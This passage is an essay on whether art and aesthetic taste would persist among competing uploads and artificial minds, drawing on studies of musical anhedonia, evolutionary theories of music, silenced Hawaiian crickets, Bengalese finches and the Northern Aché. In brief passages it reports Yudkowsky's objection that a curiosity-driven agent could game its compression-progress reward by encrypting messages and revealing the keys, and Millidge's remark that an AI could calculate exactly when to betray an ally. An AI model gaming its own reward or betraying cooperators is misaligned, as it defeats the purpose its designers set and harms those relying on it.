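In Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, uploads replace their own mental functions with purchased ones, and could lose art without anyone setting out to remove it. Once engineers can isolate one upload's mental functions and connect them to another's, companies start to sell them. An upload might buy time from "Arithmetic-Modules Inc." instead of knowing arithmetic itself. It might then outsource putting its thoughts into words, and eventually running its own life, which an executive module could do after scanning its goals. Modules that follow a common standard work better together, so standards spread. An upload that prefers to think for itself is like someone who knits her own cardigans, and more efficient uploads outcompete it.

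Until such a market exists, copying might protect by-products. Suppose the best accountant among the uploads loves opera. Each of its billion copies will love opera too. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so it can separate a talent from a taste within a few generations, but copying keeps them together. Because the uploads are copied for their accounting skill, the love of opera would survive until someone produced an equally good accountant without it. A trade in modules makes that much easier, because the buyer can acquire the accounting skill alone.

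Outsourcing could even remove a taste that nobody can separate from a useful faculty. Suppose an upload spends 10 units running its own language faculty, including 1 on a love of poetry that no engineer can cut out. If it can hire a language module for 7 units and translate between the module and the rest of its mind for 2 more, it saves 1 unit by giving up both the faculty and the love of poetry. The hired module might include a love of poetry too, if skill with language requires it. But a supplier whose module worked as well without it could charge less.

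If translation used 4 units of resources instead of 2, the upload would do better to keep its own language faculty. Economists explain the size of companies in a similar way, saying that a company does for itself whatever would be more trouble to buy. Bostrom cites this literature as background. He also concedes that modules for mathematics, language and decision-making may have to fit together so closely that the most efficient package is about as complex as a human mind. But he sees no compelling reason to count on this. Human minds may be the best arrangement only for brains that can't copy their parts or exchange signals at high bandwidth.

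Some pleasures may be harder to do without. Patel suggests that advanced vocal learners spontaneously move to a beat because they find it rewarding to predict the timing of complex sounds, a reward that helps them learn. If every good learner has to enjoy finding patterns, something like musical pleasure might come with intelligence. But a purchased module comes already trained, so the buyer gets the skill without needing the pleasure that once motivated someone to learn it. Patel's idea fits minds that must keep learning for themselves better, but even they might learn from an error signal that involves no enjoyment.

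### People who get no pleasure from music

Some people today get little pleasure from music even though their related abilities are intact. In *Dissociation between musical and monetary reward responses in specific musical anhedonia* (2014), Mas-Herrero, Zatorre and colleagues identified a group of such people who were healthy, were not depressed, and enjoyed other things. They perceived music normally, but they showed no autonomic responses (the involuntary bodily changes that accompany emotion) while listening to pleasant music. They responded normally to monetary rewards, both in their behavior and in their bodies.

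Technology Networks' *Why Some People Feel No Joy From Music* reports that, in brain scans, people with the condition show less activity than others in the reward circuit when they hear music, but a normal amount when they win money. The researchers conclude that the hearing and reward systems both work but are weakly connected, which may explain the condition.

Enjoyment of music varies by degrees, so how common specific musical anhedonia is depends on the cutoff researchers choose. In *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment* (2025), Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues analyzed questionnaires from 9,169 Swedish twins aged 37 to 64. Scores ran from 20 to 100 and averaged about 71, with a long tail of low scorers. On a bell curve, about 2% of people would score more than two standard deviations below the average, and the long tail should make the real share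 somewhat larger. Not all of these people would have *specific* musical anhedonia, since some may enjoy very little of anything.

Identical twins' scores for enjoyment of music had a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.24 for fraternal twins, who share only about half as much of the genetic variation. Bignardi and colleagues estimate that genetic differences account for 54% of the variation in enjoyment among these people. About 70% of that genetic contribution was independent of the genes that affect musical perception and general responsiveness to rewards.

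Selection can act on differences of this sort. If the people who became parents scored 2 points below their generation's average, their children would score, on average, about 1 point below it, other things being equal. The 70% figure suggests that musical enjoyment could fall a long way before people began to hear less well or care less about other rewards. So the pleasure of music, at least, seems less tied to useful abilities than defenders of the by-product argument would hope.

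Losing the pleasure of music could still have disadvantages. People with musical anhedonia respond normally to winning money in a laboratory, but the condition might harm their friendships or mood. The twin study compared musical enjoyment with two other traits, and the same genes could affect many more.

Musical anhedonia may also be less specific than its name implies. *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* describes a person called BW, who gave joyless answers to 91% of the questions about sounds on a test of physical pleasure, compared with an average of about 20% in the control group. BW's answers about other pleasures were in the normal range, so BW seems to have lost the enjoyment of sound in general. However, *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged in people with musical anhedonia* reports that people with the condition keep one of music's pleasures. Brain damage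 can also cause musical anhedonia, and *Brain disorders and the biological role of music* notes that the circuits involved lie close to those that process human voices. An engineer who carelessly removed the enjoyment of music might therefore also make friends' voices less moving.

Music is also only one source of beauty. Someone who feels nothing during a symphony may love paintings or sunsets. An engineer trying to remove all aesthetic capacity might have to find and cut a separate connection for each art and for natural beauty. Damaging the reward circuit would be simpler, but it would also reduce the pleasure people take in everything else.

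### How the forecast differs from the signaling account

If people could easily check the qualities that concerts signal, they might stop holding concerts for that purpose, even if the musicians' minds hadn't changed. Easier checking wouldn't affect singing that is a by-product of other abilities, because people weren't singing to prove anything.

Cheap mind editing has the opposite effect. If art is a by-product, a competitor loses nothing by removing it once engineers can do so cleanly, and gains the time that art took up. Competition would still protect the love of art in artists whose reputations depend on art, as long as that love helps them perform. How long art lasts could therefore depend on which of the two technologies arrives first.

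The accounts also differ about minds that engineers build from scratch. If art is a signal, something like it could arise again, because artificial minds competing for one another's trust might need displays that are hard to fake, whatever their design. But if art is a by-product, it comes only with the structure that produces it. Artificial minds would probably have other by-products, but there is little reason to expect a love of music among them.

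## Does art do useful work that competitors would keep?

Other theories imply that competitors would lose a good deal by giving up art, because it helps people cooperate, bring up children or learn. If art helps with cooperation, the rats who gave it up on Alexander's island might find more food but still lose to the sect of artists, who would hold together better in a fight. Whether descendants would keep art for such reasons depends on whether they would face the same problems and whether they could solve them with fewer resources.

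### Dancing instead of grooming

Many researchers think that music evolved because it holds groups together. In *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding*, Savage, Loui and colleagues (2021) suggest that grooming, which monkeys and apes use to maintain friendships, took too long in groups of more than about 20 because it is done mostly in pairs. If each friendship took an hour of grooming a week, an animal would need 19 hours a week to keep up with everyone in a group of 20, and 99 hours in a group of 100. Many people can dance together at once, so a three-hour dance takes no longer with 100 people than with 20.

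Most music has a steady beat, a small set of fixed pitches and a lot of repetition. These features make it easy to predict what the other performers will do next, so a crowd can stay in sync for hours. Correct predictions activate the brain's reward system, and dancers come to associate the pleasure with the people around them. The same features are much less useful to someone singing alone, which is one reason Savage and colleagues think group performance shaped them. Like Patel, they allow that people may have invented early forms of music before selection favored musical ability, much as people took up dairy farming before genes for digesting milk spread.

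Experiments support the claim that music can cause bonding. Young children shared more after a musical game than after a similar game without music. Adults who met regularly to sing felt close to one another sooner than adults who met for other activities. Babies aged 14 months helped a stranger more if she sang a song they knew from a parent than if she sang one they didn't know. It is less clear that music is necessary for these effects, because the reviews that Savage and colleagues cite could not establish whether music or a steady beat matters more than other kinds of coordinated behavior. Fritz (2021), in *Is the MSB hypothesis (music as a coevolved system for social bonding)*, admires the theory but thinks it is so broad that it will be hard to test.

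The theory allows for large societies without music. If a species lives in larger groups than its musical abilities would suggest, Savage and colleagues expect it to have found other ways to coordinate. In naked mole rats, some members of the colony suppress reproduction in the rest, and the queens of some social insects control their workers with chemicals.

### Choirs that warn and lullabies that reassure

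In a rival article in the same issue, *Origins of music in credible signaling*, Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2021) doubt that selection could have favored music for its bonding effects. If dancing made everyone more generous, a mutant who enjoyed the others' generosity without becoming more generous herself would do better than they did, and her descendants would spread. Music also takes time and energy, and the noise may attract predators. Language can coordinate a group with much less time and energy, and they give the example of a racing boat's coxswain, who shouts "row!" rather than singing.

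Their own proposal is that group music shows outsiders how strong an alliance is. People need practice to perform in close synchrony, so a tight performance is good evidence that they have worked together for a long time. Enemies should then keep away, and possible allies should take an interest. Magpie-larks, Australian birds that sing duets, behave roughly this way. Pairs that have been together longer are more likely to sing well-coordinated duets. Resident males sang more in response to recordings of well-coordinated duets than to sloppy ones, as if the coordinated pairs seemed more threatening. Across nearly 10,000 bird species, group signaling was more than twice as strongly associated with defending a territory as with stable social bonds.

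Mehr and colleagues explain lullabies differently. A baby can feel that an adult is holding it but can't tell whether the adult is paying attention. Singing is good evidence of attention because an adult can't sing to the baby and chat with someone else at the same time, or adjust the song to the baby's reactions without watching the baby. The evidence has to be good because the interests of mother and baby differ slightly. A mother may have other children to look after, while each baby would benefit from more than its share of her attention.

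Two rare genetic disorders offer a test of this idea. Infants with Angelman syndrome demand more care than other infants, and people with the syndrome relax less than usual when they hear music. Both effects are reversed in Prader-Willi syndrome. We would expect this pattern if music reassures children that they have a parent's attention, but the bonding theory does not obviously predict it.

But the bonding theory explains some things better. In *Toward inclusive theories of the evolution of musicality*, a reply to 60 commentaries on the two articles, Savage, Loui and colleagues ask why group songs have a steady beat, which helps outsiders join in, if the songs are meant to impress those outsiders. A group that wanted only to advertise its size could make as much noise as possible, as many frogs and insects do. Savage and colleagues count only three commentaries that accepted the case against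 social bonding, and say most treated the two theories as compatible. The theories do seem compatible, since a group needs some cohesion before it can advertise it.

Uploads would change both kinds of display. A thousand copies of one upload could play in perfect time when they first met, so a tight performance would no longer show that the performers had practiced together. Copied uploads would also have no childhood, so there would be no child to sing lullabies to. Descendants who still had to grow up might want evidence of their parents' attention, but a readable record of the parents' thoughts would be better evidence than a song.

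### Making things special

Ellen Dissanayake extends the argument from music to all the arts. In *What Is Art For?* (1988) and *Homo Aestheticus* (1992), she argues that people evolved a tendency to "make special," which means setting apart something ordinary, such as a face, a tool or a way of walking, by decorating, repeating or exaggerating it. They do this especially on important occasions they can't fully control, such as births, hunts and funerals. Ceremony gives anxious people something to do together and focuses their attention on what the group thinks important. Dissanayake traces the tendency to the way mothers play with babies, using exaggerated faces, drawn-out sounds and repetition.

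Her evidence that making special was useful is that societies everywhere put a lot of time and effort into it. She thinks selection would have removed such a demanding habit if it did no good. As with Grosse's argument, though, selection may have been too weak to remove it. Her theory is better at explaining when people make art. According to Mehr and colleagues, people in societies around the world sing when they heal the sick, mourn the dead, work and greet visitors. Courtship does little to explain singing on these occasions.

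Descendants who worried and forgot things might still need ceremonies to calm them and help them remember. But an upload that could reduce its own anxiety and make a memory permanent would have less reason to make ceremonial art, such as face paint for a funeral.

### Stories as practice

In other theories, art helps people learn. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides ask in *Does Beauty Build Adapted Minds?* (2001) why people spend so much time on stories they know to be false. If stories were useful only as a source of facts, people should prefer true ones.

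When wolf cubs wrestle in play, they develop abilities they will need in later fights. Tooby and Cosmides argue that many human abilities are also unfinished at birth and need the right experiences to develop. Fiction lets people experience betrayal, courtship and danger at little risk. People keep the invented events separate from their beliefs, so a child who pours tea for a toy bear doesn't conclude that bears drink tea. This practice brings no immediate benefit, but people keep doing it because they enjoy stories and beautiful sights.

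Children everywhere start to pretend without anyone teaching them, which fits the theory. It would take more evidence to show that people who hear many stories about betrayal handle real betrayals better.

Minds that can copy themselves would need much less practice of this kind. If one upload spends 1,000 hours reading novels and then makes a million copies of itself, that averages 3.6 seconds of practice per copy. The copies would need more only when their circumstances changed, and even then a novel might not be the best choice. Pilots, for example, practice emergencies in flight simulators, which teach them more about handling an aircraft than a novel would.

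### Beauty as compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a theory of beauty that could apply to any mind that learns, with or without a childhood. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he starts from the fact that a regular pattern has a short description. An observer who has noticed that the sun rises every day doesn't need to store each sunrise separately. Schmidhuber proposes that an observer finds one thing more beautiful than other comparable things if it can describe that thing more briefly using what it already knows. He calls something *interesting* while the observer is still learning to describe it more briefly, and defines interestingness as the rate at which its beauty to that observer increases.

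Suppose a drummer keeps repeating a bar of eight beats, each either a hit or a rest. A listener who knows nothing about the bar needs one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, for each beat, so the whole bar takes 8 bits. Suppose also that after *n* hearings, she gives each beat a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being the same next time. A beat with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits to describe, so the bar takes 8 × log₂(3/2), or about 4.7 bits, the second time she hears it. It takes about 3.3 bits the third time, 2.6 the fourth, and 1 the eleventh.

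The savings from one hearing to the next are therefore 3.3 bits, then 1.4, then 0.7, and only 0.1 by the eleventh hearing. By Schmidhuber's definition, the bar is then more beautiful to her than ever, but it is also almost completely boring. If the drummer tossed a coin for every beat, each bar would still take about 8 bits, and she would be bored because there would be no pattern to learn. She would become interested again if the drummer introduced a variation with its own pattern.

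Schmidhuber thinks an agent should get a reward for this kind of progress, because an agent that understands its past better can usually predict its future better. He regards art as a by-product of the drive for such progress. People tire of a song after hearing it ten times in a row, but they also avoid music so unfamiliar that they can find no pattern in it. Listeners who have studied Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more than those who haven't, presumably because they can hear its structure.

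### Would any learner need such a reward?

Schmidhuber concedes that a sufficiently general learning program would discover curiosity for itself if curiosity helped. But the discovery might take an enormous amount of computation, so he recommends building curiosity in when a learner has limited computing power and rarely receives other rewards. A learner also has to guess where it can make progress before it spends time looking. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, treat interestingness as a rule of thumb for making that guess. People use taste similarly when they choose a book, since they can't read the whole library first.

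*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a mind can do the useful part of this work without enjoying it. Such a mind would estimate how much a piece of information was likely to help, and investigate when the benefit justified the effort. Even when the benefit is hard to foresee, as when an odd patch of ground hides treasure, a mind could learn from experience that odd patches are occasionally worth checking, and check them when that took little effort. The chess program Stockfish beats the best human players without feeling any thrill of victory. The page also rejects the hope that AIs would value beauty because a sense of beauty helps mathematicians make discoveries.

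This seems right about pleasure. But estimating the value of information also takes computation, and no mind could do it for everything it might look at. Any limited learner will need shortcuts, and a good one is to attend to patterns that are new but learnable. This habit has something in common with taste, but a learner that would drop it for a better shortcut doesn't care about beauty for its own sake.

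Even a learner that did pursue compression progress for its own sake might not make anything people would recognize as art. When Schmidhuber presented the idea at a conference in 2009, Yudkowsky objected that the agent Schmidhuber described could build a machine to encrypt simple messages and then reveal the keys. A million zeros, once encrypted, look like a million random digits, but with the key the agent can describe them in a few hundred bits. This saves almost a million bits, compared with the 7 saved by learning the drummer's bar. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, also notes that not everything interesting by Schmidhuber's definition interests people. He adds that people prefer rewards arranged so that they don't have their fill too soon, often even when other rewards would bring more compression progress.

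### Could competition produce similar values again?

Alexander's parable treats competition as a force that destroys values. In December 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge replied in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that competition also created them, since humans evolved love and friendship under harsh competition. Competition also doesn't make everything alike. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single type has replaced the rest. When one type becomes common, others do well by specializing against it.

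Groups that cooperate usually beat individuals who fight among themselves, so selection favors affection between allies and anger at cheats. Millidge describes play and curiosity as drives that make a learner explore. Since many animals have something like these drives, he thinks competing AIs might develop them too. He also doubts that leisure protects values the way it does in Alexander's parable. He thinks that when selection relaxes, traits mostly drift at random, often toward things nobody values.

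He expects humanlike values to emerge only under certain conditions:

- The agents have roughly equal power, so that several of them can restrain any one.
- They can gain by dealing with one another.
- They are able to cheat, and so need ways to prevent cheating.
- They remember how others behaved and meet them again.
- They can communicate well enough to cooperate.
- They can't calculate the best action every time, and so rely on general rules such as "don't steal."

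Millidge concedes that AIs might not meet all of these conditions. One AI might become far stronger than the rest. AIs might merge instead of trading, or read one another's thoughts, which would make cheating nearly impossible. An AI with enough computing power could work out exactly when to betray an ally, so it would not need a rule against betrayal.

The talk doesn't mention art, but its argument could extend to art if art grows out of play and curiosity, or if groups need it to cooperate. Dogs and otters play a great deal without producing pictures or songs, so play evidently isn't enough, and a curious mind could satisfy itself with engineering problems. Millidge expects AIs to be very good at cooperating because they could transfer states of mind directly, which he compares to telepathy. If so, they might have strong alliances without any of the rituals people use to form them.

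A reader commenting below the transcript argues that someone who acts like a friend only for the benefits isn't really a friend, and will stop once the benefits end. By the same reasoning, an upload that holds concerts only to keep its workforce loyal doesn't value the music itself, and will stop holding them once they no longer serve that purpose.

### Cheaper ways to do the same work

Every theory that art is useful faces the objection that competitors might not need art to get its benefits. If the bonding theory of Savage and colleagues is right, people took up music partly because it bonded more of them in less time than grooming did, and a still faster method would have the same advantage over music.

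A three-hour dance every week takes about 1.8% of an upload's time. Suppose some uploads get the same cohesion from a data exchange lasting a few seconds, and that all uploads copy themselves in proportion to the time they have left. The uploads that exchange data would go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 510 generations. If a generation lasted two days, that would take less than three years.

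In *After Interregnum, Indra's Net*, a 2023 essay on whether superintelligent successors would make art, Chakrabarti gives a reason to expect such methods. Minds with similar designs could simulate one another's decisions, and they might share their source code to avoid conflict. Art communicates ambiguously, which is part of what people enjoy about it, but minds that could read one another directly would have less need to communicate this way.

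One mind can read another without becoming attached to it, just as two generals can know each other's plans perfectly and still be enemies. A dance may change how the dancers feel, but an upload that wanted to become more loyal could do so more quickly by editing its feelings.

How much minds would reveal to one another depends on how far their interests agree. Mehr and colleagues note that when a signaler and its audience want the same thing, neither has reason to lie, and selection makes their signals as efficient as possible. The cells of a body communicate this way, and a billion copies of one upload working toward a shared goal might do the same. Rivals have more reason to be secretive, because a company that opened its workers' minds to a competitor would reveal its plans. So elaborate displays seem most likely to last among minds that need one another's trust but would lose too much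 by letting others inspect them. Human families and nations are like that, and some future societies might be too.

Chakrabarti also makes a case for art's survival. People have used art in religion, in building communities and as a store of wealth, and existing tools tend to gain new uses through evolution. A practice that does several jobs is harder to replace. Suppose a yearly festival uses 4 units of a town's resources and does four jobs: it bonds the townspeople, impresses the neighbors, calms the children and passes on stories. If the best substitute for each job uses 1.5 units, replacing the festival would take 6, so the town keeps it.

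But cheap substitutes could end the festival even if they covered only some of these jobs. If the price of two substitutes fell to 0.1 each while the other two still cost 1.5 each, the town could get all four jobs done for 3.2 units, less than the festival costs. Art might therefore disappear while it was still the cheapest single way to do several of its jobs.

Sea shanties lost their practical use in a similar way. Sailors sang them to keep time as they hauled on ropes, and then steam engines took over the hauling. People still sing shanties in pubs and folk clubs, where they are under no pressure to work as fast as a machine.

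## What happened when animals and people lost song or dance?

Forecasts that uploads would replace dance with data exchange rest on theory, because there are no uploads to observe yet. But biologists have watched crickets lose their song within a few years, and anthropologists have described a people who apparently stopped dancing and stopped singing to their babies. These cases give some idea of how fast a display can disappear and whether the desire to perform disappears with it.

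### Crickets that fell silent

Male Pacific field crickets rub their wings together at night to make a song that attracts females. In Hawaii the song also attracts *Ormia ochracea*, a North American fly that biologists first recorded there in 1989. The fly leaves larvae on the singing male, and they burrow in, eat him from the inside and often kill him.

As Milius recounts in *Science News*, the biologist Marlene Zuk found in the 1990s that the flies had infested about a third of the crickets on the island of Kauai. In 2001 she heard only one male calling. In 2003 she heard none, but she saw plenty of crickets by headlamp, more than there had been in years. Most of the males had a mutation, called flatwing, that removes the sound-making structures from the wings.

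Zuk and her colleagues described the change in 2006. The mutation had spread in fewer than 20 generations, or about five years, and *Responses of intended and unintended receivers to a novel sexual signal* reports that it silenced over 95% of males. Alexander's rats needed about 190 generations to give up art when foragers had a 5% advantage. By the same arithmetic, going from 1% to 95% in 20 generations takes an advantage of about 46%. If flatwing started at around 1%, its advantage to males must have been even larger, because the mutation is on the X chromosome and two-thirds of X chromosomes are in females, who don't sing anyway.

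Silence protects a male cricket from flies but makes it harder for him to find a mate. Rayner, Yusuf and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic signatures of adaptation across a landscape of crickets*, compared the two effects. In 489 ten-minute trials at 11 sites on three islands, traps that played cricket song caught 415 flies, while an equal number of silent traps caught one. From these catches and estimates of how long crickets live, they calculated that avoiding the flies multiplied a male's reproductive success by 2.08 on average. An earlier study had estimated that silence reduced his success in attracting mates to 0.61 times that of a singing male. Multiplying the two figures gives about 1.27, so by these estimates silent males have higher reproductive success overall.

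Silent males do better only where the benefit of avoiding flies exceeds a factor of 1/0.61, or about 1.64. Silence was clearly an advantage at three of the 11 sites. It was a disadvantage at one site on Kauai, where only one fly was caught in 36 trials and many males still sing. At the other seven sites, whether silence helped varied from night to night. These figures are rough because they rely partly on life spans and infection rates from related species.

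Selection explains the crickets' loss of song much better than chance does. Drift, the random change in how common a type is, can be strong in populations this small. But flatwing arose separately on Kauai and Oahu, and biologists have found silencing mutations only in Hawaii, the one place where the crickets are known to live alongside the fly. Rayner and colleagues also sequenced the genomes of 300 males and found 40 genetic variants whose frequency varied with the number of flies. Of these, 33 lay close to a region associated with curly-wing, a newer mutation that also silences males.

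The crickets' song was still useful when they lost it. Silent males had nearly 40% less success with females, but they outcompeted singers because singing had become so dangerous. So even if art helps descendants bond or learn, they could lose it if its disadvantages grew large enough. For uploads, the danger might come from rivals who studied a performer's improvisations to predict how it would bargain. If art only took time, selection against it would be weaker, but upload generations could be very short. At two days each, 20 would take 40 days. The crickets lived with the fly for at least 14 years before anyone noticed flatwing, but an engineer could make a similar change to uploads without waiting for a mutation.

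### Silent singers and quiet songs

Flatwing males, which a mutation has silenced, were still trying to sing about 50 generations after Zuk found them. According to *Silent singing crickets still going through the motions* (2018), they move their wings in patterns indistinguishable from those of singing males, and they spend energy doing it.

This is only weak evidence that uploads would keep a desire to make music after they stopped making it. The fly attacks males it can hear, so males could escape it by moving their wings silently. Competition for time would put pressure on the movements themselves, because they use up hours. An engineer who wanted a more productive upload would start by removing the urge to practice.

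Silent male crickets, called flatwings, still find mates, partly by settling near a singer and intercepting the females he attracts. Zuk, Bailey and colleagues studied this between 2005 and 2012 in *Sexual Signal Loss* (2018). At 559 spots over 103 nights, they removed every cricket from a circle two meters in radius, played recorded song for 20 minutes and counted the crickets that came. Every male they counted on Kauai was a flatwing, though they almost always heard a few callers nearby. About half the males on Oahu were flatwings, and at Hilo, on the island of Hawaii, they found none until 2010.

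Crickets from quieter places approached the loudspeaker more readily. Laboratory experiments suggest that this is a flexible response to growing up in silence, and that crickets could already respond this way before flatwing appeared. Hawaiian females had also become less demanding about song than females elsewhere. *Decoupling of sexual signals and their underlying morphology facilitates rapid phenotypic diversification* notes that courtship song indicates traits such as immune function, so these females may lose something by accepting silent males.

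Listeners who never play could spread among uploads in a similar way. They would enjoy other uploads' concerts while spending their own time on work, and would do well as long as somebody still performed. They might even replace the performers entirely, despite depending on them. Singing males have been absent for several years from three of the sites that Rayner and colleagues surveyed.

Some male crickets have begun to make new sounds. *How relaxed preferences facilitate the evolution of novel animal signals* lists at least four newer types of male, including "purring" and "rattling" ones, whose faint songs help hide them from the fly. One of the new signals may be private, in that female crickets can use it and the flies largely miss it. So a display that becomes dangerous may survive by changing form. Uploads who feared spies might likewise perform only for friends, but privacy wouldn't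 help if the problem was that concerts took too much time.

Silence may also have harmed the crickets as a group. Males and females both invest more in reproduction if they grow up hearing song. Genomic evidence suggests the breeding population fell sharply after the fly arrived and kept falling as silent males spread. Rayner and colleagues think the loss of singers could have made the decline worse, though the fly alone might explain it. Either way, silence would have kept spreading wherever silent males left more offspring than nearby singers.

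### A finch whose song grew more complex

Biologists call selection relaxed when a pressure that used to maintain a trait weakens or disappears. Lahti et al. (2009) reviewed what happens to such traits, and one of their examples is the stickleback, a small fish that has lost much of its armor in some populations. In the best-known case of birdsong under relaxed selection, where birds lived in cages and people chose their mates, the song became more complex instead of decaying.

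About 250 years ago, bird keepers brought white-rumped munias to Japan from elsewhere in East Asia. The munias' descendants, Bengalese finches, are popular cage birds and, according to *To Tame a Songbird*, willingly foster other birds' chicks. Breeders selected birds for how well they reproduced in captivity, as *The domestication of the larynx* notes, and paid no attention to song. Yet the biologist Kazuo Okanoya and his colleagues found that the finches' songs were more complex than the munias'.

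"Complex" here refers mainly to the order of the notes. If a bird always sings note B after note A, a listener who knows the song needs no further information to predict what follows A. If the bird sings B half the time and C the other half, the listener needs one bit of information. Munias sing their notes in a fairly fixed order, and the finches vary the order much more.

One explanation is that wild munias need simple songs to recognize their own species. A female who mates with a male of a closely related species may have infertile young, and a simple, stereotyped song makes this less likely. Caged finches don't face this danger. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* describes a test by Kagawa and colleagues, who compared three wild munia populations in Taiwan and found more complex songs where fewer closely related species lived nearby. Three populations is a small sample,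 but the result suggests that relaxed selection can make song more complex even without domestication.

Stress may also matter. Corticosterone is a stress hormone that affects how the song system develops. Suzuki and colleagues found less of it in the droppings of Bengalese finches than in those of munias, including munias raised in captivity, so captivity alone doesn't explain the difference. Calmer birds might develop a song system capable of more elaborate songs. Female choice is another possibility, since breeders who favored fertile pairs could have favored males whose songs encouraged females to breed.

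The finches' songs may instead be unpredictable because the birds copy poorly. Young males learn their songs from older birds, and *Vocal learning* attributes part of the unpredictability to the finches copying only some of what they hear and improvising the rest. This improvisation could be creative or careless. By Schmidhuber's standard, unpredictability alone doesn't make a song beautiful or interesting, since a drummer who tosses a coin for every beat is also unpredictable.

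The finches are like the rats that happen to reach an empty island. They are also some evidence against Millidge's view that traits mostly drift at random when selection relaxes, because at least two of the explanations involve more than drift. But the finches have had food and shelter for 250 years, and uploads competing at subsistence would lack that security. Uploads with a secure income might be in a similar position to the finches while it lasted.

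### How often animals lose their ornaments

Biologists often use sexual selection to explain why males have elaborate traits, and until about 2000 most research on it focused on how males gained these traits. In *Widespread loss of sexually selected traits*, Wiens (2001) reviewed studies of evolutionary family trees and concluded that losses of these traits are also widespread.

Such studies infer the past from living species. Suppose that A and B are each other's closest relatives, followed by C, D and E in order of increasing distance, and that males of every species except B have a crest. A single loss in B's lineage explains this pattern if the common ancestor of all five had a crest. An ancestor without one would require at least three changes, so the single loss is more likely. The inference is less secure if crests are much easier to gain than to lose, or the reverse. It also gives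 little evidence of whether selection or chance removed the crest.

Eyespots have evolved and disappeared several times in the peacock's family, according to a study by Kimball and colleagues described in National Geographic. The study compared nearly 2,000 stretches of DNA from 15 groups of birds, including the three that have eyespots on their feathers. Pheasants and their relatives have lost several kinds of ornament at higher rates than they have gained them, but they have gained the traits males use to compete with one another at a slightly higher rate than they have lost them.

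Ornaments can persist even when lineages lose them often. Suppose that in every million years a plain lineage has a 10% chance of gaining a crest and a crested lineage has a 30% chance of losing one. Each crest lasts about 3.3 million years on average, but in the long run a quarter of all lineages have crests, since 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. Crests persist because some of the many separate lineages keep evolving new crests.

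Descendants who edited themselves might have far fewer separate lineages. In the market for mental modules that Bostrom imagines, one popular module could remove the same taste from millions of minds at once. Art could still return if something rewarded it, as mate choice rewards crests. But the record of animal ornaments offers reassurance only for worlds with many independent populations, and even there a lineage may go millions of years between losing an ornament and regaining one.

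Most of the losses Wiens reviewed also happened too long ago for anyone to observe. Zuk and colleagues point out that biologists have seen sexual traits evolve rapidly in only a handful of cases, so the Kauai crickets are unusually fast. They show how quickly song *can* disappear under severe pressure.

### The Northern Aché

Many researchers thought dance and lullabies were human universals, including the anthropologist Manvir Singh, whose own surveys supported the idea. Then another anthropologist, Kim Hill, told him that the Northern Aché of eastern Paraguay had neither, and the two published the evidence in 2025. Hill lived with the Northern Aché for 122 months between 1977 and 2020 and never saw anyone dance or sing to a baby, according to Neuroscience News' *Dance and Lullabies May Not Be Human Universals After All*. As far as Singh and Hill know, no other anthropologist has seen them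 do either.

It is hard to prove that a practice doesn't exist, but Hill had many chances to hear lullabies. Nautilus' *This Plaintive Song Is From a Land Without Lullabies* (2025) puts his fieldwork at 3,000 nights. If he had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of hearing a lullaby on any given night, he would still have had about a 95% chance of hearing at least one. According to Tarita's *This Indigenous Group Doesn’t Sing to Babies or Dance* (2025), he and his colleagues also spent thousands of hours recording what women and infants did.

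Northern Aché adults sing alone, except in the church singing that missionaries introduced. Men sing mostly about hunting and women mostly about dead relatives. In a song Hill recorded in 1978, a woman remembers her father cutting down palm trees and says "I don't hear his axe anymore." Children sometimes imitate the adults' songs. Parents calm their babies with tickling, funny faces and playful speech.

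Singh and Hill think that earlier generations of the Northern Aché had dance and lullabies and lost them. The Southern Aché play flutes and dance together, as photographs in ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025) show. DOBES's *Aché* describes reunions between bands of the Ypeti Aché, a southern group, at which everyone sang and celebrated. Genetic evidence suggests that the Northern Aché are related to earlier farming communities whose other descendants dance and sing lullabies.

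The Northern Aché also lost farming, shamanism and the ability to make fire. They kept fires going by carrying burning sticks and blowing on the embers. The ability to make fire is useful to people who live in a forest, so its loss suggests a cause other than uselessness. Singh and Hill argue that the population shrank so much that skills and customs disappeared when the people who knew them died.

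A dance is more likely to be lost when few people know it. Suppose each person who knows it has a 50% chance of never teaching it to anyone. If 20 people know it, the chance that none of them passes it on is about one in a million. If only three do, it is one in eight. Real losses would be more likely than this, because an epidemic can kill many of the dancers at once.

The timing of the loss is uncertain. Singh and Hill favor an early date, during population collapses among the ancestors of the Northern Aché. UC Davis' *Study suggests dance and lullabies aren't universal human behaviors* also mentions a later possibility. Between 1959 and 1978, deforestation, attacks by colonists and epidemics forced the Aché onto reservations, and the Northern Aché gave up their puberty ceremonies and hunting magic during this period. Some elders can still describe those customs. If dancing had ended at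 the same time, they would probably remember that too, so the earlier date seems more likely.

Nothing suggests that dancers had fewer children than other people, or that selection changed anyone's genes. The evidence fits people losing the practice of song or dance much better than it fits their losing the capacity for it. Virtually all humans have a natural capacity for music, according to *No progress since Darwin and Spencer?* (2026), a blog post on the evolution of music, and Singh allows that people may have evolved to dance and to respond to lullabies. The Northern Aché took up singing in church when missionaries taught them. Individuals can lose their taste for music, as Darwin said he had in later life, but a whole people would be unlikely to lose it in a few generations.

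The case is a problem for theories in which people need group music to hold together. Patel and von Rueden (2021) had already argued that collective, synchronized music is far from universal in small-scale societies, and that theories based on bonding or on displays of alliance are incomplete until they explain why. The Northern Aché had other rituals. At some reunions, ten to fifteen bands decorated themselves with charcoal and vulture down and settled grievances by fighting with two-meter clubs. They evidently kept their society going without dancing, though nobody knows whether it would have worked better with dancing.

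### Chance losses among minds that copy themselves

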